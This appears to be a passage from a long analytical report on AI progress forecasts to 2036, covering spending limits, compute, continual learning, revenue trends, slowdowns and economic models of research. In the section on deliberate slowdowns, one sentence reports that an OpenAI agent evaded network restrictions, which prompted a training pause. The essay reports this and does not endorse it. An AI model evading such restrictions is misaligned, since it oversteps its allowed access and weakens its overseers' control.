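Developers get most of their extra computing power by spending more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to the Financial Times. Spending can't grow at that rate for a decade. The table assumes that world output is about $123 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year, including inflation.

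| Year | Spending at 77% annual growth | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.7% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 5% |
| 2032 | $22 trillion | 14% |
| 2036 | $219 trillion | Over 100% |

The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, so the 2030 figure would require nearly a fifth of all investment to go to AI, which is extraordinary but not absurd. The 2032 figure would require more than half, so growth in AI investment will almost certainly slow before then. The outcome depends on how capable AI is by that time.

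Money may limit progress before physical constraints do. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could become before electricity, chip production, data or communication delays between chips stopped it growing. They found that electricity and chips were the tightest limits, but still thought a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030, though they did not claim that anyone would pay for it.

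*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizons. It assumes that better algorithms also depend on computing power. Since horizons and computing power have both grown exponentially at steady rates, the model makes their growth rates proportional, so if computing power takes twice as long to double, horizons do too. In one scenario, based on OpenAI's projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

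We can apply the same rule to a sudden stop in spending growth. Epoch estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so a flat budget buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a quarter of the old growth rate, so the doubling time for horizons would lengthen from four months to about 17.

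If spending stops growing at the start of 2028, the 80% horizon would reach a working year around the end of 2033 instead of in May 2029. If AI also has to close the 40-fold gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work, the date moves to about 2041. A spending plateau alone would delay progress on METR's tasks by less than five years, but together with poor transfer to real work it could keep progress modest for a decade. The model excludes a software-only explosion by assumption, so anyone who expects one will reject these dates.

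Spending growth could stop even sooner if investors lose confidence. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at $518 billion or more. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Have No Idea How Close the AI Bubble Is to Popping* says Anthropic cannot cancel 80% of its commitments, and argues that investors now expect more than even unprecedented growth can deliver. Some companies that rent out chips are also exposed. CoreWeave and its competitors borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand would keep soaring, and interest rates have since risen (Blodget, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*).

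But investors were still funding AI companies in December 2026. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever, and its shares were trading 45% above the listing price. It also made an adjusted operating profit in the third quarter, earning $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing. OpenAI was in a weaker position. It was losing far more money than Anthropic and had recently accepted a smaller funding round at a lower valuation than it had sought, though it ended September with over $130 billion on its balance sheet.

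The clearest sign of a spending plateau would be cuts to the big four's investment plans along with falling chip rents. Todd found the opposite in spring 2026, when the price of computing had risen 30% in four months.

### If today's methods lack an essential ability

A language model learns almost everything it knows during training. Afterwards it can use the text its user gives it, but it doesn't get better at a job over months as a new employee does. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, cited this lack of "continual learning" in October 2025 when he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away.

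Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the larger gap is in understanding the physical world. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He often compares their training data with a child's experience. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry roughly two megabytes a second, so she has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, which is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. But the child has learned how objects fall, bend and break, which people rarely write down. LeCun therefore wants to train "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in a physical scene rather than which word comes next.

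Patel used to be one of the main advocates of the missing-learning argument. When he went on the Limitless Podcast (*Dwarkesh Patel*) to promote his book, which covers AI from 2019 to 2025, the podcast summarised his view as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

He changed his mind because of what he expects from AI research, not because models had learned to learn. He still says GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job, but he now expects AI to become good enough at AI research to fit as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year. He thinks that would be enough to supply the missing abilities. Kokotajlo gave Patel a similar answer, predicting that weaknesses such as needing too much data would "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research accelerates.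 If they are right, superintelligence would be delayed only by missing abilities that AI can't help to find.

Dario Amodei doubts that the ability is necessary. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026) reports his view that what a model learns from the text in front of it falls somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. That may be enough for a task that takes a few days, but it seems less likely to be enough for a job in which someone spends years learning which colleagues to trust and why past projects failed.

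There is good evidence that today's models lack this kind of learning, but that is weak evidence about models in 2036. The field can change a lot in ten years: the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017. Karpathy's decade ends in about 2035, so he is predicting human-level AI within the next ten years. LeCun's claim is about one method, and another could succeed.

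Two of Erdil's predictions should help test this argument. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam (an online store with tens of thousands of games) and control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The first requires learning unfamiliar rules quickly, and the second requires some understanding of physical objects. If AI still couldn't do either by 2030, despite much higher scores in mathematics and programming, LeCun's case would look considerably stronger.

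### If training works only where answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests in seconds, but a company may not know for five years whether its strategy was wise. Abilities trained on easily checked work might not transfer to other work.

In February 2026 Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", but one of his main doubts was about tasks that nobody can verify. In the same interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel noted that there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. Researchers had published curves showing how much models improved with more computing power in the earlier stage of training, when they learn to predict text, but outsiders have no comparable curve for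 estimating how far reinforcement learning will go.

In METR's study of Anthropic, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani acknowledge that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. A reader of Todd's article raised a related objection to extrapolating time horizons, arguing that a junior programmer who gets good at tasks lasting several weeks doesn't automatically become able to plan and lead a project with a million lines of code.

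Patel replies that techniques often spread far beyond the problem they were invented for. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also works well for generating text and images. Reasoning models first worked on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other things. He also thinks AI research has plenty of checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar game. Another is whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

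Cindy Wu objects that Patel overlooks most of the work of building AGI, which she thinks is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't exploit. She says this takes data that somebody has to create. Patel responds by citing a study, which he helped fund, of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs, and that most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and AI-generated text. AI researchers can filter data and generate text without expertise in any other field.

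That answers only part of Wu's objection. Filtering web pages improves the general stage of training, but it doesn't provide a way to grade a legal negotiation or a management decision, where the transfer problem is worst.

If AI skills transfer poorly from verifiable tasks to other work, progress would be modest overall but still large in some fields. Amodei says that even in a world without his "geniuses", AI could do every verifiable task. thezvi adds that this covers more work than it seems to, because people can split many jobs into parts and check each part. Machines could be far better than people at mathematics and much of engineering but still be mediocre managers. That would not meet any of the definitions of superintelligence used earlier.

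If transfer is the obstacle, the gap between benchmark scores and performance on messy work should keep widening, as Naam says it has so far. If the gap narrows over the next few model generations, this argument will be much weaker.

### Erdil's slower path

Erdil's forecast doesn't depend on any of these barriers. He mainly doubts that there will be a "software-only singularity", in which better AI produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months without more chips or real-world data.

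Without an intelligence explosion, AI improves only about as fast as people can add chips and collect data. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes supporting evidence from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. On this view, limits on spending determine when machine cognition will far exceed human cognition.

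If we treat his 20% chance of AI beyond any human expert before 2029 and his 2040 median for full automation as forecasts of one milestone, the implied chance is about 10% a year until 2029 and about 4% a year from then until 2040. The drop makes sense because an explosion would most likely begin soon after AI takes over AI research, and if it doesn't, only the slower path is left. The same arithmetic gives about a 42% chance by the end of 2036. His real figure for AI beyond any human expert may be higher, since full automation is probably harder.

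The best reply to Erdil comes from METR's study. thezvi (2026) quotes Paul Christiano's observation that the data are consistent with progress having roughly doubled even with diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, which should have held it back. But Erdil gave his forecast three weeks after METR published, so he had probably taken the study into account, and one doubling at one company doesn't show that progress will double again. If Anthropic's speed-up stays near its present level through 2027 while the company's models keep improving, Erdil's view will look much more plausible.

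Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their dates suggest. According to Patel, both consider Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% or more fairly close, and both think either figure is high enough that governments need a plan.

### Why is revenue slowing while AI speeds up?

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. In late 2026 it seemed to contradict the other measures.

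*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. By August 2026 it had grown another 3.5-fold, from $30 billion to $105 billion. Growth then slowed sharply. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 141% in the second quarter but by only 45% in the third, and Blodget calculates that it barely grew between July and September. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's outlook.

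If OpenAI stays at $50 billion and Anthropic reaches the $74 billion that investors now expect by year-end, their total will be $124 billion. That would be four times the total at the start of the year but only 18% more than in August, which works out to growth of roughly 50% a year. METR found that Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast as before over much of the same period.

Only some of the possible explanations suggest a decade of modest progress. METR's estimate relies partly on internal models that customers couldn't buy. Anthropic had also been taking business from OpenAI, and Todd warned in the spring that Anthropic's growth might slow once it had caught up. Competition from cheaper models is also a likely cause. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models, which anyone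 can download and run, accounted for more than a third of AI use, up from 23% a year earlier. Companies satisfied with last year's level of ability may spend less on AI even as the best models improve.

The explanation most favourable to sceptics is that AI is improving at things customers don't much need. OpenAI's sales are some evidence against this. They surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled after the disappointing release of GPT-6.2. Customers evidently still pay more for a model they find clearly better, and one poor release could explain two flat months. A better test will come when Anthropic sells the models that METR measured. If revenue stays flat for another two or three quarters despite those models' scores, the scores will deserve less trust.

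Forecasters who use revenue as evidence should also accept it when it points to later dates. In August, Lifland and colleagues adopted revenue as one of two new ways to predict when AI will automate coding, though they preferred their measure of how much AI speeds up programmers.

Slower sales growth could also slow progress, because revenue pays for chips. Anthropic's revenue target for 2028 is $190–200 billion. Reaching it from $74 billion would take growth of about 60% a year, while the investors' forecast implies only about 35% a year since July.

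### A deliberate slowdown, or a shock to chip supply

AI companies paused some work in 2026, but too briefly to have much effect on a forecast for 2036. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September, after an agent evaded network restrictions, the company paused training of its most capable models and then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the Associated Press and Reuters reported. Anthropic said in August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

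A coordinated slowdown, which Amodei called for in an essay of 12 September, could matter much more. SpaceXAI joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind in backing the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Yet The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed another internal training run in September or October, which shows that the call had had little effect by then. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since a company that slows down alone mostly helps its competitors.

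Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He told Patel that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Security therefore affects how long any pause could last.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No major government has adopted such a ban. It would keep progress modest for a decade only if at least the United States and China kept to it until the mid-2030s. A shorter pause might delay superintelligence by less than the length of the pause, because factories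 would keep making chips that researchers could use as soon as it ended.

A war or blockade could stop progress without anyone intending it. Taiwan makes around nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, and a new factory takes several years to build. Existing data centres would still run, so AI wouldn't get worse, and researchers could keep looking for better algorithms. But computing power would almost stop growing, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model the time horizon would then almost stop growing too.

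### Which sceptical predictions have held up?

Some forecasters moved their dates later just before progress sped up. In January 2026, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that Kokotajlo's group now expected superintelligence around 2034. It quoted Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, who said many people had pushed their dates back as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. By April, Kokotajlo's group was moving its dates earlier again because coding agents had improved faster than it expected.

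thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives another example. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

| Prediction | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: a model trained on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | Wrong. Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year. |
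| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong about measured ability, which has kept rising on Epoch's index. |
| Greenblatt: a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 | Probably too low, though the low end of METR's range would fit it. |
| Karpathy and Patel: models don't learn on the job as people do | Still true |
| LeCun: language models will not lead to human-level intelligence | Unresolved |
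| Naam: the feedback from AI research is too weak for an explosion | Disputed since METR's study |

The sceptics' failed predictions were mostly about what a model could answer or how well it would score. Their claims about learning over months and doing whole jobs have held up better. Those abilities are harder to measure, so people may also take longer to notice if the claims become false. Marcus also dismissed *AI 2027* as "a work of fiction", and we'll know by the end of 2027 whether its date was wrong.

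### What odds do the forecasts imply?

Nobody quoted here gives a probability that AI will level off near its present abilities. Leveling off would require more than one of these obstacles at once, because a missing ability wouldn't stop progress in mathematics, and a spending plateau wouldn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms.

Published forecasts give rough odds that AI will fall short of human level through 2036. The figure is over 80% for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, over 60% for its superforecasters, about 58% for Erdil, at least 50% for the AI Impacts survey, below 50% on Metaculus, and about 10% for Amodei, if his "country of geniuses" counts as the milestone. Some forecasters expect large changes much sooner. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to build its own successor without human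 involvement. Todd, writing before METR's study, thought the trends would probably produce something like AGI in three or four years even without any acceleration.

The odds that machines don't get *far* past people are higher, because superintelligence is a harder milestone. The rough calculation from the AI Impacts surveys gave a 14% chance of superintelligence by 2046, and so an 86% chance that it doesn't arrive by then. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year implies at most a 67% chance of not having it by 2036, and probably much less, since it could also arrive in the nine years after that.

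His forecast also assumes that nobody slows down. As an invented example, a forecaster might give a modest decade a 10% chance if development continues freely and an 80% chance under a lasting international slowdown, which she thinks is 30% likely. Her overall probability of a modest decade is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the slowdown. For people who expect fast progress, whether the next decade is modest depends mostly on what governments and companies decide.

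## Why is human thinking seen as the limit on science and technology?

Bostrom's claim that brain power is the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation depends on an argument about where progress comes from. It has five steps:

1. Technological progress comes from new ideas.
2. New ideas come from skilled thinking.
3. Skilled thinking is scarce, and people can expand the supply only slowly.
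4. Machines that think as well as skilled people would make it abundant.
5. Progress would therefore speed up.

The argument that human thinking limits progress covers all of science and technology, while Good's argument for an intelligence explosion applies similar reasoning to the design of machines. There is good evidence that sustaining the same pace of progress takes more and more research effort, but much weaker evidence that thinking is the scarce part of that effort.

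### Where ideas come from

Most economists would agree that long-run progress depends on ideas. If a country only adds more of the machines it already has, each new machine soon adds little to output. For example, a weaver who can work only one loom gains nothing from a second. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the stock of capital has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution, but capital earns only about a quarter of all income. If capital and output both grow 2% a year, capital accounts for about half a percentage point of the growth in output.

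Economists use the term total factor productivity (TFP) for the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. It includes inventions, better management and anything else that gets more output from the same inputs, so "ideas" has a broad meaning here.

It is harder to show that more skilled thinkers produce more ideas, because countries that hire more researchers also change in other ways. Migration comes closer to an experiment. After 1933 many Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany for the United States, and the economist Petra Moser and two colleagues found that American patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields.

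George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that when Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1991, American mathematicians in the same specialities published less. They saw no sign that the newcomers had greatly increased the total amount of mathematics. Universities had a limited number of jobs, so the newcomers partly displaced Americans. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite this study and the one above as suggestive evidence that more researchers produce more research, but this one gives them little support. It suggests that extra talent achieves less when something else, such as jobs, is scarce, even in a subject that needs almost no equipment.

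### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research productivity in particular products, firms and industries, and in the American economy as a whole. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If chip density grows 35% a year with one unit of research effort, and later takes 18 units to grow at the same rate, research productivity has fallen to an eighteenth of its old level.

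The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but the industry came to need more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, a more than 20-fold increase, while productivity grew no faster at the end of that period than at the beginning. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

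Clancy reviews these results and related evidence from other papers in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, and agrees that each improvement keeps taking more effort across varied fields. Other economists later found falling research productivity in Germany and China too.

The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. After twenty-one doublings, a modern chip has about two million times as many transistors as one from the early 1970s, so a 35% increase now adds about two million times as many transistors as it did then. If we count transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen enormously.

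This objection is relevant to whether scientists have become less effective, but much less so to a forecast. A forecast depends only on how much more effort it takes to keep technology growing at a given percentage rate. Both ways of counting give the same answer, which for chips is at least 18 times as much effort.

Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. A company that spends $100 million when such a worker earns $100,000 counts as having 1,000 researchers, even if a third of the money went on equipment. Their data therefore show that progress requires ever more *research*, but they can't show whether the extra research was mostly thinking or mostly laboratories and test factories. Step 2 of the argument depends on it being mostly thinking.

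The fact that new ideas are getting harder to find doesn't mean that progress will stop, as *Draft for comment*, an essay about this research, says in its full title. Growth can continue as long as research effort rises quickly enough, so the supply of researchers matters a great deal.

### Why the supply grows slowly

The world has roughly ten million researchers, about one person in 800. If their number kept growing at 4% a year, it would take more than 50 years to reach one in 100 of today's population, so there is no immediate shortage of people to recruit.

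People as able as current researchers may be scarce. The most able tend to go into research first, so adding researchers lowers the average ability. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, research by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) attributes about half of the apparent inefficiency of adding researchers to this decline. The other half presumably comes from causes such as duplicated work. Copies of an AI system would be as able as the original, so adding them would avoid the decline in ability but not necessarily the duplicated work.

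New researchers also take longer to train. The economist Benjamin Jones (2009) calls this the "burden of knowledge". To improve on what is known, a researcher first has to learn it, and there is more to learn in each generation. She can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, which means relying on colleagues for the rest. Jones found all three changes in data on American inventors, who were older when they first patented something, moved between fields less, and worked in larger teams.

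In a separate study, Jones found that Nobel laureates and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning. Starting at 31 instead of 23 would shorten a career that ends at 65 by about a fifth.

This mechanism is the best evidence that the human mind is part of the limit, because better instruments don't shorten a scientist's training. But Jones's findings may have other explanations. Universities may keep young scientists in junior positions for longer because permanent jobs are scarce, and teams may grow because modern equipment takes several people to run.

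### What if the institutions are to blame?

Research may have become less productive because institutions got worse at organising it. Scientists spend a lot of time applying for grants, committees tend to prefer safe proposals, and universities reward people for publishing often. *Draft for comment* contrasts the economist Robert Gordon, who thinks the slowdown is natural, with Tyler Cowen, who has written about it as a phase that America will eventually get over. Cowen's view leaves more room for reform.

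Bad institutions can't easily explain the whole decline in research productivity. Chip makers compete fiercely and don't depend on grant committees, yet their research productivity fell too. The decline also appears in countries with quite different universities and funding systems.

If institutions did explain most of the fall in research productivity, governments could speed up science without AI by changing how they fund it. Adding machine researchers to the same system might also help less than expected, because committees that reject unusual ideas would keep rejecting them however many applicants there were. But ideas would be easier to find than Bloom and colleagues' figures suggest, so a company that ran AI researchers outside those institutions might make progress even faster than the standard models predict. Which effect was stronger would depend on who controlled the AI and whether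 it needed permission to use a laboratory.

### Which constraints are cognitive?

At least seven of the constraints on research consist mostly of limits on human thinking.

| Constraint | Today | With abundant machine thought |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Each expert needs years of study | Developers train one system and copy it |
| Attention | A researcher can pursue only a few questions at once | Copies could also pursue questions that nobody has time for |
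| Reading across fields | Nobody can read more than a tiny part of the literature | One system could know every published field and look for connections |
| Experiment design | A team compares a handful of designs | A system could compare thousands before anyone runs one |
| Analysis | Researchers leave much of their data half-explored | Copies could test each new hypothesis against every old dataset |
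| Software | Many scientists write their own code without much training | Every project could have custom, well-tested programs |
| Coordination | A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people to keep informed, and a team of 100 has 4,950 | Copies could share complete records instead of holding meetings |

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could do much more than remove these delays. It could spend the equivalent of a million years studying an area of mathematics discovered only five years ago, or work on one problem for thousands of consecutive human lifetimes. If laboratory time were scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing, running and analysing the most useful experiments. They also point out that evolution didn't shape human brains for science, so a system trained specifically for research might be much better at it.

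Some of these constraints would ease less than the table suggests. A model can learn quickly from papers, but much expertise, such as how to keep a difficult cell culture alive, has never been written down. Copies with the same training may share blind spots, and they would still have to divide work and settle disagreements. Human attention could even become scarcer if people had to approve what a million machine researchers proposed.

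Designing experiments also requires research taste, so abundant machine thinking with poor judgement would help much more with software and analysis than with choosing what to study.

### How fast could thinking become abundant?

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year developers can run about 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability as the year before. They attribute a factor of 10 to more efficient models and 2.5 to additional chips. As evidence for the efficiency gain, they note that the price of matching one early ChatGPT model on a standard test fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (word fragments) in under three years.

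They imagine AI starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert human researchers. If that grew 25-fold a year, AI would match the world's ten million researchers in about 17 months. At their more conservative rate of fivefold a year, it would take just under three years. Either would be far faster than training new human researchers.

These rates don't show when the first expert-level system will exist. They are also based on the assumption that companies use a steady share of their chips for research, although paying customers want the same chips. The price figures come from a test with set questions, so they may exaggerate how quickly the cost of good scientific judgement will fall.

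### From abundant thinking to faster progress

Several people have argued that abundant machine cognition would speed up progress about tenfold or more. Christiano (*Three impacts of machine intelligence*, 2014) predicted that growth, and especially intellectual progress, would speed up at least tenfold. He expected four-year periods with more change than the previous 200 years.

Christiano begins with a simple story in which a year of human effort halves the cost of doing some task with computers, and AI then takes over the work of improving computers. Because AI's own cost has halved, the same budget buys twice as much effort, so the next halving takes six months, the one after that takes three, and progress becomes infinitely fast within a year. Christiano says reality is very unlikely to be so simple, since returns to effort diminish and cheaper thinking isn't always faster. But he expects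 the story to break down only far past human level. He also gives reasons concerning economic growth more broadly, such as robots that can build more robots.

The story assumes that each halving takes the same amount of effort. We can check this against Bloom and colleagues' data. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took about 15% more effort than the one before. If each doubling of density also doubled the available research effort, each would take about 57% as long as the one before. Christiano's loop would therefore still accelerate for chips, but less sharply.

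The loop looks much weaker for the economy as a whole. By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, when the overall level of technology doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes almost nine times as much research effort. A loop across the whole economy would therefore need research effort to grow far faster than technology.

In a 2021 series of blog posts, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the argument a more specific milestone, AI that can do all the human work needed to advance science and technology. He called it PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". It wouldn't need to be conscious or good at anything else.

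Karnofsky explained how more thinkers could speed up progress by imagining a machine that copies people. For most of history, more people had more ideas, which produced more food and so more people. This feedback loop ended when richer families stopped having more children. Copies of AI researchers would restore it, because a company that earns more can immediately run more of them. He put the chance of AI this transformative at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. The argument is convincing about the supply of thinkers, but it assumes without showing that this supply is what limits progress.

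In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei tries to justify that assumption for one science. He expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks we should ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence".

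Amodei, who used to work in biology himself, guesses that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He gives three reasons to think that many more talented researchers could make them ten times as often:

- The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck.
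- Researchers could have made many of them years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.
- Successful projects often started small, with little money and low expectations, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than resources.

He adds that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.

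The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better equipment and better students, which help her make another. The CRISPR example also depends partly on hindsight. Researchers first noticed the repeated sequences in 1987 but didn't show experimentally that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Some of those 25 years were therefore spent finding out what the sequences did. Smarter scientists would probably have shortened the delay considerably, but not eliminated it.

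Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments take a fixed amount of time and have to be done in sequence. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. These views are consistent if AI can run any number of projects at once but can't finish any single project in less than a few years. He lists other factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, including missing data and the law, but expects AI to find ways around many of them.

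AI researchers as a group are undecided. In surveys by AI Impacts, they gave a chance of about 50% to an intelligence explosion in which technology of all kinds would advance more than ten times as fast within five years once AI did nearly all research. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median answer had stayed the same in every round since 2016. The respondents know how AI works, but most have no special knowledge of how biology or engineering advances.

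### A century in a decade, step by step

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most explicit estimate. They conclude that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI matches the total research effort of humanity. They use the same kind of formula as the one for AI software earlier, now applied to the whole economy. If *A* is the level of technology and *R* is research effort, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to

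*R*^0.75 / *A*^2.4.

The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work, so 100 times as much effort speeds up progress only about 32 times. The exponent 2.4 measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and comes from Bloom and colleagues. The estimate then proceeds as follows:

1. Without AI, research effort grows 4% a year. The formula then gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century.
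2. To fit that century into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast. Effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5, then grow 40% a year to offset the increasing difficulty. Over ten years this comes to 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620.
3. In the conservative scenario, training runs stop growing when AI reaches parity with people. Better algorithms still contribute a factor of 2.5 a year and additional chips a factor of 2, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.
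4. Ten million is far more than 620. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would produce over 300 years' worth of progress.

The paper's calculations need two corrections, neither of which undermines its conclusion. At one point it describes the conservative increase as ten billion-fold, but the factors in its table multiply to ten million. Solving the formula for smooth growth, without the initial jump, also gives slightly different answers. Effort would have to rise about 2,600-fold for a century of progress, and a ten million-fold rise would produce about 280 years' worth.

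So far the estimate treats research as pure thinking. A version that includes laboratories and equipment uses American data in which labour makes up about 70% of research spending, and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and physical inputs. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the required increase rises from about 620-fold to over 7,000-fold, rounded up to 10,000-fold.

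The elasticity matters far more than any other input, as the formula shows when we change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Normal years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| Thinking is the only input and grows ten million-fold | About 280 |
| Thinking is the only input and grows only 3,200-fold | About 100 |
| Physical inputs make up 30% and stay fixed, elasticity 1 | About 170 |
| Physical inputs make up 30% and stay fixed, elasticity ½ | About 18 |

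Even if the supply of AI labour grows thousands of times less than expected, a century of progress in a decade is still possible. But if the elasticity is one half, as in Amdahl's law, the estimate falls to less than two decades' worth of progress. Unlimited thinking could then raise effective research effort at most 3.3-fold. We can't determine the right elasticity from data on labour's share of research spending, because those data show how much researchers use of each input today, not what would happen if one of them became almost free.

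MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable case in a note that credits the economist Phil Trammell. If progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, because AI systems run out of work they can usefully do in parallel, a ten million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. That case is even weaker than they suggest, because progress would reach that speed only at the end of the decade. Over the whole decade, the same formula gives about 70 years' worth of progress.

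They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Physical inputs could increase, because abundant AI thinking would make experiments more valuable and people would build more laboratories, later with the help of robots. AI could also replace some experiments with simulations and get more from existing data.

They add that slow fields wouldn't hold back average progress. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up the difference. But they concede in another note that we can't simply average progress across fields, because an industry that becomes far more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. A thousandfold improvement in mathematics might therefore raise overall productivity much less than a modest improvement in construction or health care.

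## Which limits would remain when thinking is cheap?

Even if thinking cost almost nothing, progress would still depend on experiments, equipment, energy, laws and habits. Better thinking would loosen most of these limits, though some would take decades and a few would never loosen. How quickly they loosen matters a lot, because a century of progress in a decade may be impossible if physical inputs stay fixed.

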